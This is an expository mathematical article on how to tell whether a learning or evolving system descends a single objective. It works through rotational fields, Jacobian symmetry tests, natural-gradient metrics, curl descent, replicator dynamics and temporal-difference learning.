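# Non-gradient dynamics: how to tell whether a learning or evolving system optimizes a single objective

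## What it means for a system to follow a single objective

Non-gradient dynamics are motions that do not run straight downhill on any single function. The subject belongs to the theory of dynamical systems, the mathematics of change over time. It comes up wherever something adjusts step by step, such as a neural network in training, a population under natural selection, or two traders who keep revising their bids. In some of these systems one quantity falls at every step, and it seems fair to say that the system minimizes that quantity. In others, each part improves by its own measure while the whole system returns to where it was. People readily say that both kinds of system "optimize" something, and an observer can mistake one for the other for a long time. The mathematics needed to tell them apart is mostly elementary and uses a picture of arrows on a plane and a little calculus.

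### Three fields in the plane

The state of a system is the list of numbers that fully describes it at one moment. With two adjustable quantities, the state is a point (x, y) in the plane. A neural network's state has one coordinate per weight, and there may be billions of them, but the same ideas apply. A vector field gives every state an arrow whose direction and length show the direction and speed of change there. In the plane, a field consists of two formulas, one for x', the rate at which x changes, and one for y', the rate at which y changes. Following the arrows from a starting state produces a path called a trajectory. A state whose arrow has length zero is a rest point.

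A function V(x, y) can assign each state a height, as on a relief map. The gradient of V, written ∇V, is the arrow whose components are the slopes ∂V/∂x and ∂V/∂y. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length is the steepness. A gradient system moves in the opposite direction, with x' = −∂V/∂x and y' = −∂V/∂y, and V is called its potential. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is this motion in small finite steps, as Venturi explains in the university course notes *Conservative and gradient systems*.

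The simplest example is x' = −x, y' = −y. At the point (2, 1) the velocity is (−2, −1), which points straight at the origin. The potential is V = ½(x² + y²), a round bowl with its bottom at the origin, and every path follows a straight line toward that point. The distance to the origin shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

In the system x' = −y, y' = x, by contrast, the arrow is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at the point (0, 1), and everywhere it is at a right angle to the line from the origin. Each state therefore moves counterclockwise around a circle and returns to its start after 2π, or about 6.28, units of time. No potential can produce this rotation, because the work around a closed loop would have to be zero. Work, a concept from mechanics, is the sum over the small steps of a path of each step's length times the part of the arrow that points along it. In a gradient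 system, each step contributes the height lost on that step, so the total is the height at the start minus the height at the end, which is zero for a closed loop. But on the circle of radius 1, the rotation's arrows have length 1 and point in the direction of travel, so the work is the circumference, 2π. A potential would have to decrease all the way around the circle and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

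The same contradiction appears in the formulas. The potential must be xy plus a function of y alone to give x' = −y, and −xy plus a function of x alone to give y' = x. Each equation has a potential that fits it, but no single potential fits both.

A local version of the test uses the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the field. Its first row gives the response of x' to small changes in x and y, and its second row gives the response of y'. In a gradient system the two off-diagonal entries are both −∂²V/∂x∂y, so the matrix is symmetric. The Jacobian of the bowl has rows (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The Jacobian of the rotation has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and it is antisymmetric because its diagonal is zero and its off-diagonal entries are opposites. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) bases its analysis of learning in games on the fact that every Jacobian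 can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix. A nonzero antisymmetric matrix at a point shows that the field has a rotational part there, which no potential can produce.

The eigenvalues of the Jacobian describe the motion near a rest point. An eigenvalue is a number λ by which the matrix multiplies some displacement without changing its direction, and such a displacement then grows or shrinks like e^(λt). If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part is the rate of growth (or decay, if negative) and its imaginary part is the rate of turning, in radians per unit of time. The bowl has the eigenvalue −1 twice, so displacements shrink without turning. The rotation has eigenvalues ±i, so displacements turn but keep their length. Symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, from which Venturi concludes that paths of a gradient system cannot spiral into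 or out of a rest point.

Adding the two fields gives x' = −x − y, y' = x − y, with eigenvalues −1 ± i. Paths now circle the origin as they approach it. The distance shrinks by a factor of about 535 in one full turn, so the path hardly looks like a spiral on an ordinary plot. The system converges as reliably as the bowl does, but it still has no potential, because the bowl's arrows cross the circle at right angles and add nothing to the work, which remains 2π. The height ½(x² + y²) falls at the same rate, x² + y², in both systems, so recording only the height over time gives identical curves for the bowl and the spiral. The two systems differ in their direction of travel. The spiral's arrow makes an angle of 45 degrees with steepest descent at every state except the origin.

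### Four claims of decreasing strength

"This system follows an objective" can therefore mean several things, and it helps to have them in order.

1. The motion is the ordinary gradient of a function. The potential then fixes the resting places, the route and the speed. This is true of the bowl and false of the other two fields.

2. The motion is the gradient of a function under some other metric. A metric is a rule for measuring distances and angles at each state, and which way is steepest depends on it. In formulas the motion becomes −G⁻¹∇V, where G is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero arrow a positive length. Take V = x² + xy + y² and let y learn three times as fast as x, so that x' = −(2x + y) and y' = −3(x + 2y). The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are −1 and −3, which rules out an ordinary potential, yet the system is plainly descending V with unequal learning rates.

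3. Some function falls along every path. A Lyapunov function is one that never rises along a path, and a strict Lyapunov function falls along every path except at rest points. It shows that the system cannot go back, and says little about the route. The spiral has one, ½(x² + y²).

4. No function falls along every path, because paths return. The rotation is of this kind.

The Lyapunov function has to be strict, because a constant function never rises and so every system has a weak one. In the rotation, ½(x² + y²) is a weak Lyapunov function only because it stays constant along each path. A strict one cannot exist if a path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its start. Suppose a continuous function always fell along such a path. After one unit of time, it would be lower by some fixed amount and could never rise again. But continuity requires its value to be near the original whenever the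 path is near enough to its start, which is a contradiction.

It is harder to say how far apart the middle two claims are. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta, Chill and Fašangová, 2012) proves the claim in its title, but guarantees a suitable metric only away from the rest points. Some systems that fail the ordinary test are therefore gradient systems under a different metric, and *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) extends this result to a wide class of learning rules that improve a score. The spiral is a gradient system everywhere except at the origin, its only rest point. *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (Bárta) shows that no metric works at a rest point whose eigenvalues have an imaginary part, at least if the Lyapunov function is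 twice continuously differentiable. The paper's example has the same eigenvalues as the spiral, −1 ± i.

*A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, by McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, gives a formula that makes the border between falling and returning easier to see. It writes the motion as a matrix L times ∇V. With V = ½(x² + y²), L for the bowl is minus the identity matrix, which reverses the gradient. Turning the resulting arrows by 45 degrees and lengthening them by a factor of √2 gives the spiral, and turning them by 90 degrees gives the rotation. At any angle short of 90 degrees, V still falls along every path. Similarly, a model of wind-induced oscillation in the same paper conserves a quantity when there is no damping, but has a strict Lyapunov function with even slight damping. The distinction is exact in theory but may be very hard to draw from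 a short record of a lightly damped system.

Eigenvalues do not always show whether the motion converges, either. McLachlan and colleagues also cite the system x' = −y − x³, y' = x − y³. Its Jacobian at the origin is the same as that of the pure rotation, with eigenvalues ±i and no sign of decay. Yet x² + y² falls along every path at the rate 2(x⁴ + y⁴), and the motion converges, though very slowly near the end.

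A large system may also be of different kinds in different regions. Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous flow on a compact space (roughly, a closed and bounded one) has a function that is constant on a recurrent part and falls strictly everywhere else. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) surveys this result and its later refinements. Conley counts a state as recurrent if the flow can bring it back to itself with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a circle on which one arc consists of rest points and everything else moves in one direction. Without nudges, each state travels to the arc and stops, and there is a function that falls strictly everywhere except at the rest points. With tiny nudges, a state can cross the arc, after which the flow takes it round again. So when a learning system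 has noise in its updates, the noiseless rule may have an objective while the noisy one keeps circulating.

None of the positive claims identifies a unique objective. In the bowl, 3x² + y² falls along every path just as x² + y² does. *On Lyapunov functions and gradient flow structures in linear consensus systems* (Mangesius and Delvenne, 2015) gives a less trivial example, a network in which each node moves toward the values of its neighbours. When the links are symmetric, the motion is ordinary gradient descent on the disagreement between linked nodes. It is also gradient descent, under another metric, on the squared distance from the common average. Both descriptions are correct, and the motion alone gives no reason to prefer either as the network's true objective.

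### Two objectives in one system

Games are the most familiar source of rotation. A game has players, each with a set of strategies, and a payoff to each player that depends on what all of them choose. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each strategy, such as playing heads 70% of the time and tails 30%. A game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero. A Nash equilibrium consists of one strategy for each player, possibly mixed, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one, but players who learn may not find it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that the dozens of existing learning dynamics typically converge only in special classes of games.

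Matching pennies is the smallest case in which each player has an objective but the pair does not. Two players, Even and Odd, each show a coin. If the coins match, Even gets +1 and Odd gets −1; if they differ, Even gets −1 and Odd gets +1. Let a and b be the amounts by which Even's and Odd's probabilities of heads exceed one half. Even's expected payoff is then 4ab and Odd's is −4ab. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000) models players who each adjust by gradient ascent on their own payoff. In this game, that gives a' = 4b and b' = −4a, which is the earlier rotation, but clockwise and four times as fast. The Nash equilibrium, where both players toss fair coins, is at the centre, and play that starts elsewhere keeps circling it instead of settling there. The same problem appears if the players start from two heads and take turns switching.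 Odd gains 2 by switching to tails, and Even then gains 2 by switching to tails as well. Odd gains another 2 by switching back to heads, and Even gains another 2 by following. The players have made gains totalling 8 but are back at two heads, so no shared score can have risen with each gain.

The rotation comes from the opposed payoffs rather than the learning rule. If Odd receives the same payoff as Even, the same two learners follow a' = 4b, b' = 4a, which is gradient ascent on the shared payoff 4ab, and the eigenvalues change from ±4i to ±4. For games between these extremes, *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) treats the real part of the eigenvalues as the cooperative component and the imaginary part as the adversarial one, much as the spiral combines the bowl with the rotation. Letcher and colleagues point out a practical problem with having no single objective, since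 there is then nothing to measure progress by. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and their losses are not a useful guide to whether the images are getting better.

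## Checking a known learning rule for a rotational part

When the formula of a learning rule is known, we can use calculus to determine whether the rule follows the ordinary gradient of some function. The formula defines a vector field f with one component for each adjustable quantity. If the rule learns from random samples, f is the average update. The check has three steps: computing the Jacobian of f and testing its symmetry, splitting the Jacobian into symmetric and antisymmetric parts, and integrating f around a closed loop.

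### The symmetry test

As in the plane, a rule with a smooth potential has a symmetric Jacobian J. This means that ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ equals ∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ for every pair of quantities, so J equals its transpose Jᵀ, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged. One unequal pair of entries at any state rules out a potential. Showing that a potential exists is harder because every pair must be equal at every state, and checking this usually takes algebra rather than sampling.

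A network with 1,010 weights has 509,545 pairs to compare. A faster test picks two random directions u and v and compares u·Jv with v·Ju, which are equal if J is symmetric. Standard software computes Jv and Ju without storing J, and Letcher and colleagues say that two such products take as much computation as two passes of backpropagation, the usual method of computing gradients in a neural network. An asymmetric matrix almost never passes this test with random directions, unless the asymmetry is too small to distinguish from rounding error.

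The second step is to compute the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of J, S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ). The size of A relative to S measures how strong the rotation is near that state.

The third step, the loop integral, uses f but not its derivatives, so it helps confirm the earlier result and catches mistakes in the algebra. In the plane, the counterclockwise integral of f around a loop equals the integral of ∂f₂/∂x − ∂f₁/∂y over the enclosed area. A nonzero result rules out a potential, but a zero result on a single loop doesn't prove that one exists, because clockwise rotation in one part of the area can cancel counterclockwise rotation in another.

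A Jacobian that is symmetric everywhere guarantees a potential only if the domain, the set of states where the formula is defined, has no hole that a loop can wind around. Without such holes, symmetry makes the work between two states the same along every path, so minus the work from a fixed starting state is a potential. The standard counterexample with a hole is x' = −y/(x² + y²), y' = x/(x² + y²), which is undefined at the origin. Both off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are (y² − x²)/(x² + y²)², so the Jacobian is symmetric throughout the domain, but the work around any circle centred on the origin is 2π. The field is the gradient of the angle around the origin, which grows by 2π on every turn and so is not a single-valued function of the state. A rule that divides by the length of a pair of weights has the same kind of hole where both weights are zero. For such a rule to have a potential,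 the work around each hole must also be zero.

It also matters which field the Jacobian belongs to. A network has one field that changes its activities while it processes an input, and another that changes its weights as it learns. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) tracks the asymmetry of the activities' Jacobian during training. In both algorithms it compares, learning slowed once a measure of asymmetry in the connections passed about 0.6, probably because the activities no longer settled within the allowed number of steps. These results are not evidence about whether the weight updates have a potential.

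### Splitting the Jacobian and splitting the field

In general, a learning rule cannot be split into a gradient field with Jacobian S and a rotational field with Jacobian A, as Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out for learning in games in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game*. Very few fields have an antisymmetric Jacobian everywhere. In the plane, the diagonal entries of such a Jacobian are zero, so x' depends only on y and y' only on x. The two off-diagonal entries are then a function of y and a function of x, and these can be opposites at every state only if both are constant. The rotational field would therefore have to be a rigid rotation, possibly with a constant drift, and most learning rules do not turn at the same rate everywhere.

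Under mild conditions, a vector field f has a Helmholtz decomposition, f = −∇U + R, where R has zero divergence. Divergence is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, and it measures how fast a small patch of states expands. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) applies this decomposition to learning rules and notes that any asymmetry in the Jacobian can come only from R. But a nonzero R does not imply asymmetry, because R need not rotate. For example, the field x' = x, y' = −y has the potential ½(y² − x²) and also has zero divergence, so it can be assigned entirely to −∇U or entirely to R.

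Boundary conditions determine which of these alternatives applies. According to *Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* (2012), the decomposition of a rapidly decaying field is unique if U must go to zero at infinity. But the polynomials in simple learning rules grow with distance, so one must choose a bounded region and a condition on its edge, and U depends on both.

U also does not have to fall as the system moves. Its rate of change is −|∇U|² + ∇U·R, and the second term can outweigh the first. The second term vanishes if R is perpendicular to ∇U everywhere, as in the earlier spiral, where U = ½(x² + y²). *Construction of Lyapunov functions using Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition* (2019) describes a decomposition whose U is a Lyapunov function as a natural choice. Without a condition of this kind, U is a poor candidate for the rule's objective. The split of the Jacobian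 is unique at each state once the coordinates are fixed, so it is the better detector of a rotational part.

### Why mixed signs break the symmetry

Some synapses, the connections between neurons, strengthen when the neurons on both sides are active together (a Hebbian rule), while others weaken (an anti-Hebbian rule). Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, study how this diversity affects learning. Their model starts from gradient descent and reverses the sign of the update for every synapse that leaves certain neurons.

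Let L be the loss, the error that gradient descent reduces. Weight i follows wᵢ' = −dᵢ ∂L/∂wᵢ, where dᵢ is +1 for an ordinary weight and −1 for a flipped one. The Jacobian entries for weights i and j are −dᵢHᵢⱼ and −dⱼHᵢⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative of L with respect to the two weights. If dᵢ and dⱼ differ, these entries are equal only where Hᵢⱼ is zero. A single flipped weight is enough to rule out a potential, provided that its effect on the loss depends on some other weight. Flipping every weight restores the symmetry, because the rule is then gradient ascent on L.

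Ninou and colleagues find similar asymmetries in recurrent networks, where neurons feed back to one another. These can arise even if every synapse is Hebbian, because some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them. But the wiring can remove the asymmetry. In one circuit from earlier work, where only excitatory neurons receive outside input and many possible connections are missing, the remaining updates follow a gradient to a good approximation. Mixed signs are therefore a reason to run the test, but are not enough to show that a rule has a rotational part.

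### A network with two weights

The smallest example multiplies an input by a weight w1 and then by a weight w2, and should learn to multiply it by a positive number s. The loss is L = ½(s − w1w2)², and every pair with w1w2 = s is a solution. Gradient descent gives w1' = w2(s − w1w2), w2' = w1(s − w1w2). Curl descent flips the second equation:

w1' = w2(s − w1w2), w2' = −w1(s − w1w2).

The Jacobian has rows (−w2², s − 2w1w2) and (2w1w2 − s, w1²). Its symmetric part is the diagonal, and its antisymmetric part is the off-diagonal entries. The test has to cover both layers together, because each layer has only one weight and would pass by itself. The antisymmetric part also vanishes wherever w1w2 = s/2, so for s = 1 a check at the single state (1, ½) would miss the rotation. The loop integral detects it: the clockwise work around a circle of radius r centred on the origin is 2πsr², whereas for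 gradient descent it is zero.

Curl descent keeps the squared distance from the origin constant. Its rate of change is 2w1w1' + 2w2w2' = 2w1w2(s − w1w2) − 2w1w2(s − w1w2) = 0, so every path stays on a circle. A path can therefore reach a solution, where w1w2 = s, only if its circle contains one. The largest value of w1w2 on a circle of radius r is r²/2, so r² must be at least 2s.

- If w1² + w2² is below 2s, the factor s − w1w2 stays positive and the weights move clockwise forever. One turn takes 2π/√(s² − r⁴/4) units of time. With s = 1 and r = 1 that is about 7.3, and the loss swings between 0.125 and 1.125 twice per turn.
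- If w1² + w2² is above 2s, the circle crosses the solution curve at four points. Solutions with |w2| > |w1| attract nearby states on the circle and the others repel them. Every path therefore ends at a solution with zero loss, unless it starts exactly on a repelling one, where it stays.
- If w1² + w2² equals 2s, the circle only touches the curve, at two points, and paths creep toward one of these.

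Ninou and colleagues give the boundary as w1² + w2² = s, but by their equations it should be w1² + w2² = 2s. A solution requires w1w2 = s, and on the smaller circle w1w2 is at most s/2. That circle therefore contains no solution, and the weights keep moving around it.

The weights circle forever only in continuous time. A simulation takes finite steps, and each step of size η along the tangent multiplies w1² + w2² by 1 + η²(s − w1w2)². With s = 1, η = 0.01 and a start on the unit circle, the weights drift outward, cross the boundary after roughly 10,000 steps, and then converge. A long simulation can therefore suggest that the rule always succeeds eventually, even though the weights converged only because the steps were finite.

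Under curl descent, the loss changes at the rate −(s − w1w2)²(w2² − w1²), so it falls where |w2| > |w1| and rises where |w1| > |w2|. For gradient descent the last factor is w1² + w2², which is never smaller, so gradient descent lowers the loss at least as fast from any given state. Curl descent can still reach a solution first because it follows a different path. With s = 1 and a start at (2, −2), gradient descent moves straight to the origin, where both updates are zero, and stays there with a loss of 0.5. Curl descent goes around the origin and reaches a solution near (−0.36, −2.81). From (2, −1), curl descent first raises the loss from 4.5 to about 6.1, then lowers it to zero.

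### Larger networks

Ninou and colleagues used a student-teacher design to find out how much flipping a larger network tolerates. A teacher network with fixed random weights produces the correct outputs, and a student of the same shape learns to match them. Both have M inputs, N hidden neurons and one output, and in the main analysis both are linear. The compression ratio c = M/N is small when the hidden layer is much wider than the input. The test is whether the Jacobian at a typical solution in a very wide network has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, which would push the weights away from that solution.

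Flipping the rule in the first layer destabilizes the solutions once c exceeds about 0.3, and the fraction of flipped neurons changes this threshold only modestly. The stability condition suggests why. The matrix D + W1ᵀW1 must have only positive eigenvalues, where W1 holds the first-layer weights and D is a diagonal matrix with −1 for each flipped input neuron and +1 for the others. The smallest eigenvalue of W1ᵀW1 is about (1 − √c)²/c, which is greater than 1 when c is below one quarter, so the eigenvalues of the sum stay positive however many neurons are flipped. In the second layer, the readout, the fraction matters much more, and the solutions lose stability by the time half of the neurons have the flipped rule.

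In simulations with 220 neurons (M + N), 250 training examples and 100,000 passes through the data, the consequences of an unstable solution depended on which layer had too much flipping. In the first layer, too much flipping made the weights change chaotically and performance collapse, whereas in the readout the test error often still became small. When the student started 10⁻¹⁵ away from an unstable solution, the loss rose sharply, then fell as the student reached a different, stable solution. Ninou and colleagues suspect that the difference between the layers is due to the network having a single output, but they did not test this. Networks with a nonlinear response (tanh) behaved much the same way, although they became unstable at lower compression ratios.

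The speed comparison used tanh networks with 100 inputs and 10 hidden neurons. Flipping the learning rule for one readout weight, out of 1,010 parameters, made learning faster than gradient descent, and the advantage was statistically significant with 500 or more training examples. The advantage shrank as the rule was flipped for more readout weights, but it persisted with up to half of them flipped. It disappeared when the teacher's weights were large enough to make the task hard, and both rules then did poorly. Networks with ReLU, another common response function, showed a smaller gain, which took 40 random starts instead of 10 to establish. These results are all for two-layer networks with one output and unstructured random inputs, and the analysis of stability near solutions does not explain the faster learning. They are good evidence that rotation can help, though only weak evidence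 that it would help in a realistic task.

### Checking the loss separately

A learning rule with a rotational part may or may not lower the loss. The symmetry test compares the entries of one field's Jacobian with each other and does not involve any particular loss, so descent needs a separate test. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, explain that a small update lowers a loss if its inner product with the gradient of that loss is negative. For sign-flipped rules, the rate of change of L is −Σ dᵢ(∂L/∂wᵢ)², so the loss falls as long as the sum of squared slopes is larger for the ordinary weights than for the flipped ones. Gradient ascent passes the symmetry test but fails the descent test wherever the gradient is nonzero.

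Even a negative inner product at every state would not identify the objective, because, as Bredenberg and Savin show, the same updates also lower every increasing function of L. Whether the updates are steepest descent under another metric is a separate question. A positive inner product at some states does not mean that learning will fail, since the two-weight network that starts at (2, −1) has to pass through such states on its way to zero loss.

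## Checking whether another metric makes the rule a gradient

A learning rule that fails the symmetry test may still have the form −G⁻¹∇V, which is steepest descent on a potential V under another metric G. If G is known, we can check this by multiplying the field by G and applying the symmetry test to the product. If G is unknown, asking whether a suitable metric exists is nearly the same as asking whether any function decreases along every path.

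### Natural gradient descent

The metric G gives a small step d the length √(d·Gd), and the steepest direction is the one that lowers V most per unit of length. *DROGO* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, explains that a step in this direction is proportional to −G⁻¹∇V. This is ordinary gradient descent when G is the identity matrix. Otherwise it is natural gradient descent, which the paper credits to Shun-ichi Amari's 1998 work.

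Ordinary gradient descent depends on which variables describe the system, so the ordinary metric is not a neutral choice. In *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) give the example of the cost (x − 1)² for a positive quantity x. At x = 2, ordinary gradient descent on x changes x at a speed of 2. The square root of x describes the same quantity equally well, but ordinary gradient descent on it changes x at a speed of 16. With several quantities, the choice of variables can also change the direction of motion. If the quantities have different physical units, the ordinary distance between two states has no clear meaning.

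The Fisher information metric is a standard alternative for probability distributions. Under this metric, a step is long if samples would easily reveal the change. Half the squared length of a small step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, which measures how distinguishable they are. In *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, Jaćimović (2022) derives natural gradient ascent by fixing this divergence and finding the step that most increases an average score.

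### Natural selection as a gradient

Replicator dynamics are a simple model of natural selection. Let xᵢ be the share of a population that uses strategy i, and let the matrix A hold the payoff of each strategy against each other one. A strategy's payoff in the current population is then (Ax)ᵢ, the average payoff is x·Ax, and the shares follow

xᵢ' = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax).

Under the Shahshahani metric, a step d has squared length Σ dᵢ²/xᵢ, where xᵢ is the share of strategy i. With two strategies, a rise in one strategy's share from 1% to 2% is about four times as long as a rise from 50% to 51%. Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, shows that this is the Fisher metric, with the shares treated as probabilities.

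If A is symmetric, so that both sides of an encounter get the same payoff, replicator dynamics are gradient ascent on half the mean payoff, ½x·Ax, under this metric. We can check this by multiplying the field by G, which here means dividing each xᵢ' by xᵢ. This gives (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax. The second term is the same in every component, so its dot product with any step that keeps the shares summing to 1 is zero, and we can drop it. This leaves Ax, whose Jacobian is the symmetric matrix A and whose potential is ½x·Ax.

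Suppose two strategies earn 1 and 2 against themselves and nothing against each other. Then

x₁' = x₁(x₁ − x₁² − 2x₂²), x₂' = x₂(2x₂ − x₁² − 2x₂²).

The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian, −4x₁x₂ and −2x₁x₂, are not equal, so the ordinary test fails. Dividing each component by its xᵢ and removing the average gives the field (x₁, 2x₂), which passes the test and has potential ½(x₁² + 2x₂²).

Failing the ordinary test is a little artificial here, because x₂ = 1 − x₁ leaves only one variable, and a rule for one variable always has a potential. The failure is genuine with three strategies that earn 1, 2 and 3 against themselves. At shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, the steps u = (1, −1, 0) and v = (0, 1, −1) both keep the total at 1, but u·Jv and v·Ju differ by 1/8. The rule still passes the Shahshahani test.

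The geometry also gives a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. When a system follows a gradient, its potential rises at a rate equal to the squared length of its velocity. In the Shahshahani metric, this squared length is the variance of payoffs across the population. Since the potential is half the mean payoff, the mean rises at twice the variance. In the two-strategy example with equal shares, the payoffs are ½ and 1 and their variance is 1/16, so the mean payoff of 0.75 is rising at 1/8. The ascent is only local, so a population with more than two thirds in the first strategy ends up using only that strategy, with a mean payoff of 1, although the other strategy would give everyone 2.

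For an asymmetric A, the Shahshahani test generally fails, and some populations cycle. Others settle at an evolutionarily stable state, a mix that gets a higher payoff against any nearby mix than that nearby mix gets against itself. Harper shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that state to the current one falls along nearby paths, whether or not A is symmetric. So a function may fall along every path even when the Shahshahani metric doesn't make the rule a gradient.

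### Building a metric from a falling function

If a rule has a strict Lyapunov function, another metric always makes it a gradient, at least away from rest points. *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function* considers a continuous field f and a continuously differentiable function V with ∇V·f < 0 wherever f is nonzero. There is then a metric G on the set of states where f is nonzero such that f = −G⁻¹∇V.

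Bárta repeats the proof in a later preprint, and it is short. At any state that is not a rest point, some directions leave V unchanged; they run along the contour of V. The velocity f is not one of them, since V falls along it. Every step d is therefore a step along the contour plus some multiple c of f, in exactly one way. Now define a new metric in which

- the contour and f are perpendicular;
- steps along the contour keep their ordinary length;
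- f has the squared length −∇V·f, which is positive.

Under this metric, the inner product of f with d is −c∇V·f. Only the cf part of d changes V, so ∇V·d = c∇V·f, and the inner product equals −∇V·d. This holds for every d, so by definition f is minus the gradient of V. The metric varies continuously because V, f and the split do.

Shoji and colleagues write the same construction as a matrix. With y = −∇V,

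G = yyᵀ/(y·f) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span the directions perpendicular to f in the ordinary sense. Multiplying by f removes every uᵢ term and leaves y, as required. They also prove that every metric that works has this form, so the only freedom is in the choice of the uᵢ.

That freedom makes it possible to ask for the least distorted metric. The condition number of G is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and it is 1 when the metric treats all directions alike. If ψ is the angle between the velocity and ordinary steepest descent, Shoji and colleagues show that the smallest possible condition number is

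(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

This is 3 at 30 degrees, about 14 at 60 degrees, 131 at 80 degrees and 13,000 at 89 degrees. At 90 degrees V has stopped falling, and no metric makes the rule a gradient of V.

The spiral x' = −x − y, y' = x − y decreases V = ½(x² + y²). The angle ψ between its velocity and −∇V is 45 degrees everywhere except the origin, so any metric that makes the spiral gradient descent on V has a condition number of at least about 5.8. At (1, 0), the metric with the smallest condition number has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying it by the velocity (−1, 1) gives (−1, 0), which is −∇V.

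Rules that move in finite steps need more care. Shoji and colleagues obtain a true natural gradient for small enough steps, but where V is not convex, the step size allowed by their proof shrinks as ψ approaches 90 degrees. To include rules that sometimes raise the loss, they average the loss over a window of time. One of their tests needs this because the loss does not fall at every step. It trains a linear network to classify handwritten digits by feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights. If the loss is always lower at the end of the window than at the start, the average falls steadily and can serve as the objective. This is valid, but the averaged loss depends on the weights' future path under the rule, so two rules that train on the same loss have different objectives.

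### Where no metric works

If the rule is gradient descent on V under some metric G, then V changes at the rate −∇V·G⁻¹∇V, which is negative except at rest points. A closed orbit, or a path that keeps returning arbitrarily close to its start, therefore rules out every metric.

The eigenvalues at a rest point can also rule out any metric that is continuous there. Let J be the Jacobian of f at a rest point, and H the matrix of second derivatives of V there. If G is continuous at the rest point, differentiating Gf = −∇V gives GJ = −H, or J = −G⁻¹H. The product of a positive definite symmetric matrix and another symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. So, as Bárta proves, if J is invertible and has a non-real eigenvalue, no metric that is continuous at the rest point can make f the negative gradient of a twice continuously differentiable V.

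For the spiral, the best metric at (0, 1) has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), which is the metric at (1, 0) rotated by 90 degrees. Neither matrix changes as the point moves straight toward the origin. The metric therefore has different limits from the right and from above, and no single matrix at the origin can match both.

Bárta's example is the field (−y, 2x − 2y), with the Lyapunov function 2x² + y² − εxy for small positive ε. The example is correct if x' = −y and y' = 2x − 2y. However, the preprint's general convention puts a minus sign in front of the field, which would make this system spiral outward and the function increase. The eigenvalue argument holds with either sign.

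If a metric that is continuous at a rest point makes the rule a gradient, the Jacobian there equals −G⁻¹H, which has real eigenvalues and a full set of independent eigenvectors. The Jacobian of x' = −x + y, y' = −y has real eigenvalues but lacks a full set of independent eigenvectors, so no metric that is continuous at the rest point makes this system a gradient. This holds even though the system converges without spiralling and x² + y² falls along every path.

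A system that follows the gradient of one V under some metric may not do so for another V. Surace and colleagues give the example x' = −x with V = x⁴, which requires G = 4x². This G is zero at the origin, so it is not a metric there. The ordinary metric works if V = ½x² instead. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, determine which pairs of f and V have a metric when the gradient of V is zero only at its minimum and H is invertible there. For smooth enough f and V, a metric exists everywhere exactly when V decreases along the motion at every other state, f is zero at the minimum, and HJ is symmetric and negative definite there.

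Their paper also describes a result about Markov chains, systems that jump at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the chain's long-run distribution always falls. But this divergence is the potential of a gradient system only if the chain is reversible, meaning that in the long run jumps from any state i to any state j are as frequent as jumps from j to i.

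### Temporal-difference learning on a three-state cycle

Reversibility also determines whether temporal-difference (TD) learning, a common reinforcement learning method, is gradient descent. TD learning estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward expected from then on, with later rewards discounted. After a move from state s to state s' with reward r, it shifts the estimate v(s) toward r + γv(s'), where γ is the discount factor. The update treats this target as fixed, even though v(s') is also an estimate that will change.

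Take three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the move from 3 back to 1. The true values are about 2.99, 3.32 and 3.69. Let eᵢ be the error in the estimate for state i. The learner spends a third of its time in each state, so the average update is

e₁' = (0.9e₂ − e₁)/3, e₂' = (0.9e₃ − e₂)/3, e₃' = (0.9e₁ − e₃)/3.

In matrix form this is e' = −Be with B = (I − 0.9P)/3, where P replaces each error with that of the next state. The Jacobian is not symmetric, since the entry for the effect of e₂ on e₁' is 0.3 and the entry for the effect of e₁ on e₂' is zero. The rule is therefore not ordinary gradient descent on any function, as *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (Brandfonbrener and Bruna, 2019) points out for non-reversible chains in general.

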